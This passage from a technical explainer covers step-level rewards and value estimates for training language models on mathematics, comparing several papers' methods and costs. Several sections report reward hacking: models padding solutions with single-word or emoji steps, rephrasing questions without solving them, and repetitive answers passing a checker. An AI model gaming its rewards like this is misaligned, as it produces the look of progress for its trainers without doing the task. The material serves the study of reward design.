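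Giving each step its own weight also removes the protection that a potential provides, because the shaping rewards no longer cancel. For example, the corridor can be shaped with the evenly random agent's values, using a weight of 4 on the step from S to M and 0 on every other step. Going back and forth between S and M forever is then worth 1.26, more than the 1.14 for walking to the goal. Learning the weights should eventually correct this, since an agent that never finishes earns no task reward, but that depends on how well the program estimates each weight's effect.

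It also depends on the agent receiving some task reward. The weights change in proportion to the policy's value in the original task, which appears to be zero for every action if the agent has never received a reward. The weights then stay where they started, however good or bad the borrowed value is. The pole-balancing test didn't have this problem, because an unskilled agent soon drops the pole and gets its −1.

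## Value estimates as step rewards for language models

A language model that works through a mathematics problem usually earns a reward only for a correct final answer, so good early steps get no credit if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Many researchers have tried to fix this by also rewarding intermediate steps. One common automatic method for scoring these steps amounts to using another model's value function.

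### Text as a decision process

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat writing a solution as a Markov decision process. The state is the problem and everything the model has written so far. An action is the next step, such as a line of working, and the transition is deterministic because it only adds that step to the end of the text. The reward is 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The discount is usually 1, and a length limit ensures that every solution ends.

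With these rewards, the value of a state is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer from that state. Since each step leads to exactly one state, the action value of a step is the value of the text that ends with that step.

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Some process reward models learn from steps that people have marked right or wrong. Because human labels are expensive, some researchers generate labels with a second language model, called the completer. It continues each partial solution several times, and the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer becomes the label. That fraction estimates the completer's chance of success from that point, so a network trained to predict it is learning the completer's value function.

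The labelling method determines whose value function the network learns. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024), the completer writes eight continuations, and a step counts as correct if any of them succeeds. A network trained on these labels learns the value function of a stronger agent, one that gets eight attempts and needs only one to succeed. If a single attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, that agent's value is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83. Human labels of correctness don't give a value function, because a correct step counts as correct even if it gets the solution no further.

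Completers are practical because a program can restart a language model from any partial solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots can't return to an arbitrary state and try again.

### Rewarding the score or its change

Suppose a completer solves a certain problem half the time, and its chance of success changes as follows over a four-step solution. The scores are invented.

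| Step | Score after the step | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up the equation | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2. Make an awkward substitution | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3. Simplify | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4. Give the correct answer | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Inserting three lines after step 3 that restate what is already there doesn't affect the completer's chances, so each new line has a score of 0.8 and a change of 0. The total score rises from 2.8 to 5.2, while the total change stays at 0.5.

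A wrong solution can also outscore the correct one. A solution that reaches step 3, restates it ten times and then gives a wrong answer scores 9.8 in total, while the correct four-step solution scores 2.8, or 3.8 with the task's own reward. This is the direct bonus again, which confuses reward with value, and here no discount limits the total.

The changes in the table include the last one, from 0.8 to 1. Strict potential-based shaping instead gives the finished solution a potential of zero, so the last step's shaping reward is −0.8 and the four rewards add up to −0.5, whatever the answer is. Keeping the final score is harmless if it is the verified result, because it then rewards the correct answer a second time. But if a solution hits the length limit just after step 3 and the program keeps the last score, the model gains 0.3 for an unfinished answer.

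*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a reward with this kind of partial credit. The reward measures how many points of a reference solution the model has reached, so a correct solution earns a total of 1 and a failed one keeps the credit it earned before going wrong. Under that reward alone, a model that always got only 60 percent of the way would score higher than one that solved half its problems and made no progress on the rest.

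The usual conditions for policy invariance also apply to language models. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates them for step rewards, and *Length Value Model* (2026) restates them for a potential from a length-prediction model.

*SHAPE* (2026) varies the discount with the length of the reasoning, and reports better results on several benchmarks with far fewer tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes). If the task's own reward has no matching discount, the mismatch penalizes extra steps, which may be useful but changes the objective.

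### Why each step needs its own credit

Strict shaping rewards would have no effect with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, because they add up to the same total for every solution to a problem. In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions for each problem. Every token in a solution gets the same credit, which is the solution's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, shaping would lower every solution's reward and the group's average by 0.5, so the credit would stay the same.

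Crediting each step with all the rewards that follow it doesn't help much either, because the shaping rewards then serve only as a baseline unless the learner also bootstraps.

The changes in score matter when each step gets credit only for its own change. Outcome-only GRPO would treat all four steps in the table alike because the answer was correct. With separate credit, step 2 loses 0.2 and step 3 gains 0.4. A helpful first step can also earn credit in a solution that later fails. However, a step keeps the credit for raising the score even if later steps lower it again, so the shaping rewards no longer cancel.

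### Progress measured by another model

Setlur and colleagues built their 2024 method on this kind of separate credit. Each step of the model in training gets

Q(s, a) + wA_prover(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is that model's own chance of success after the step. The second term is the change in the chance of success of a separate model, the prover, multiplied by a mixing weight. The prover has the role of the small agent, although it can be any size. A trained network, the process advantage verifier, predicts the prover's advantages, so the prover doesn't have to write new continuations during training.

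Q covers the whole future, but the prover's advantage covers only the current step. If the training procedure also summed the prover's advantages over all later steps, they would add up to the outcome minus the prover's value at s. The combined credit would then average

(1 + w)Q(s, a) − wV_prover(s)

and its last term is the same for every action in the state. The model would prefer the same steps at any w, so the prover could not change which policy is best.

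Without that sum, the prover's value estimates can change which method training favours. Suppose the large model has a 0.9 chance of solving a problem by an elegant method and a 0.6 chance by a laborious one, while the prover, a weaker model, has chances of 0.1 and 0.5. Each method's credit is the large model's chance of success plus w times the change in the prover's chance. If the prover's chance before the choice is 0.3, the elegant method gets 0.9 − 0.2w and the laborious one gets 0.6 + 0.2w. Above w = 0.75, training favours the laborious method because the prover can rarely finish the elegant one.

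A good prover's advantages therefore can't conflict too much with the model's own, and they also have to distinguish the model's good steps from its bad ones. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound rises as the prover's advantages vary more across the model's possible steps, and falls as they conflict more with the model's own advantages. A prover's advantages are close to zero if it is so weak that it fails after any step, or so strong that it succeeds after any step. If the prover is the model itself, the average update has the same direction as with outcome rewards alone.

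For example, suppose that a good step raises the model's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. If a prover gets four attempts and needs only one to succeed, the step raises its chance from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of 0.25. With 32 attempts, the chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, a gain of only 0.03. In tests where a program searched for solutions using the combined score, a four-attempt prover worked better than provers with two or 32 attempts. Setlur and colleagues also tried using strong provers' action values as rewards instead of their advantages, and the trained models learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

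They then trained two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. The prover was an earlier version of one of these models, fixed throughout training. Compared with rewards from an outcome reward model, adding the advantage term improved test accuracy by more than 7 percent for both models and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. This comparison doesn't count the solutions they sampled to train the verifier.

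The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models, including the 9-billion-parameter one. This comparison nearly tests how the size of the model supplying the values matters, since the large model, the task and the training method stayed the same. However, the smaller prover was presumably also less skilled, and the two verifiers learned from different provers' solutions. The prover is small, but the network that predicts its advantages may not be.

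In the same paper, a smaller prover wasn't always better. In the search tests, the 9-billion-parameter prover was best for the 2-billion model, and a 27-billion prover was best for the 9-billion model. Only the 27-billion model did better with a prover smaller than itself. In a toy task where a single number set each policy's skill, the model started at 5 and the only provers that helped were between 8 and 15, all stronger than the model at the start of training.

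### How models exploited step scores

The other 2024 paper tested the simpler approach of adding the step scores to the reward. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some only a single word or an emoji. One such solution earned a return of 146.42. Its last few steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total.

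They proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.7, the four steps in the earlier table would get −0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0. Adding steps can't raise this total, but a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose reward.

The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets 0. For the same solution, the rewards are 0.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 0. The rewards from any step before the last through the end add up to that step's score, so later padding does not change that sum.

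Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one's. Summing the rewards from any step onward cancels every score except that step's own. Because the model chose that step, its score isn't a constant, so Delta doesn't guarantee policy invariance. The critic then subtracts the average for the state, so each step gets credit for how much its score exceeds that average, which is close to the prover's advantage in Setlur and colleagues' method.

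The table shows percent accuracy on the MATH benchmark. The first column of results is for answers generated by always choosing the model's most likely next token, and the second is for randomly sampled answers.

| Training reward | Most likely tokens | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answer and outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
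| Correct answer and step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correct answer, clipping and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Unmodified step scores did serious damage, and the two remedies prevented it. Beyond that, they helped only slightly, by about one percentage point over the reward for correct answers. The combination also improved most results for five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

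*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) later found similar problems with summed scores. It used a process reward model trained on human labels, so the scores measured correctness instead of a chance of success. Training on the sum of the scores collapsed almost immediately. In one incorrect solution, the first three steps, which only discussed the problem, received credit, while the incorrect steps in the working lost credit. A model can exploit this by discussing a problem without solving it.

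Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. In the four-step example, the score is 0.4 with or without the padding. The resulting models were about as good as models trained on verified answers and needed 30 percent as many training steps. The best model, which also used verified answers for a tenth of its training data, averaged 53.3 percent across five benchmarks. But the minimum is not a difference in potential either, so it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The researchers also describe models that cut their answers to one step or none.

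Rewards based on verified answers can also fail. In the same experiments, the answer checker accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and these caused training to collapse within five updates.

Step rewards have not always helped. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step rewards from a language model judge, rule-based checks of intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty all failed to give a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. These rewards were not value estimates, so the result is only indirect evidence about using a smaller agent's value function as a reward.

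The mixing weight matters here too. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with GRPO and step scores from a judge. With a fixed weight on the step scores, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30, and the agent ended up worse than with outcome rewards alone on all but one type of task. This was probably because the agent used up its limited number of interactions on inspection and reflection, which the judge rewarded. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

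### What the estimates cost

Comparisons at equal numbers of training updates ignore the computation needed to estimate the values. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods at equal numbers of generated tokens and at equal training time in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They did 1,668 runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down the hypotheses and main comparisons for each study in advance.

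They compute the sampled step reward by dividing a solution into six segments. At each of the five boundaries between segments, the model being trained writes four continuations, and the fraction that succeed is the value estimate. They add the change in this estimate over each segment to that segment's usual GRPO credit.

After equal numbers of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with the step reward than with GRPO alone. But the continuations took up 91 percent of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, GRPO alone made 584 updates, while the step-reward version made only 50 and ended 14.3 points less accurate.

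A second study used twelve new random seeds and also tested fewer continuations. The last three columns of the table give the difference in accuracy from GRPO alone, in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

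Training time is a fairer measure than tokens, because the model only writes the continuations and doesn't train on them, so they take less compute than other tokens. The step reward still did worse on that measure. On three other models, it ended 8 to 10 points behind at equal tokens, with three runs per method on each model. Singh and colleagues didn't test it on the remaining two.

The size of the gap depends on the setup. The main test limited solutions to 380 tokens, which the untrained model exceeded 73 percent of the time. Every run therefore learned partly to finish sooner, which favours the method with more updates. With a limit of 768 tokens, the four-continuation reward was 6.6 points behind at equal tokens. When it then got as much training time as GRPO alone, it was 3.3 points behind. The one-continuation reward was 1.1 points behind on the same measure, but this is inconclusive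 because the 95 percent interval runs from −2.8 to +0.5.

These values came from the model being trained, not from another model. As Setlur and colleagues had pointed out, a model's own advantages don't change the direction of the average update for a problem, so they can help mainly by making the updates less noisy. The result is a strong reason not to use compute to generate fresh continuations throughout training. It is much weaker evidence against using a verifier already trained on another model's solutions, which takes only a pass through a network to run.

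Singh and colleagues tested a critic that needed little compute. They used ridge regression, a simple linear method, to predict success from the internal activations of the model being trained, rather than using a separate small model. They refitted the regression at every iteration on earlier solutions. For the untrained model, it explained only about a quarter of the variation in the value of partial solutions.

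They used the critic in two ways, with 24 runs of each. At equal tokens, crediting each segment with the change in predicted value gave accuracy 0.4 points below GRPO alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the prediction as a baseline gave accuracy 0.7 points above GRPO alone. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the first version was 1.2 points below GRPO alone and the second was 0.7 points below.

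The equal-compute comparisons did not include a frozen value function from a smaller model. Such a function would need no new continuations or refitting, but it would have to be run on every solution. If it didn't already exist, training it would take more compute. It would probably become less accurate as the large model's solutions changed, whereas the refitted critic could adapt.

A separate experiment tested different weights for the sampled step reward, with equal numbers of updates and a learning rate ten times as high. At weights of 1 or less, accuracy stayed within 3 points of GRPO alone. At a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower, even though the step reward still favoured the right changes to the model. Singh and colleagues suggest that training optimised the step reward too strongly, since the model's outputs became more random and moved much further from those of the original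 model.

A critic of the same kind was more useful for choosing problems than for rewarding steps. At each iteration, it predicted the success rate on 24 candidate problems and selected mainly those near one half. With the same number of tokens, this improved accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the other four models did not improve significantly on the same set of problems. Even the two gains were modest, since GRPO alone came within half a point of them with twice the initial learning rate.
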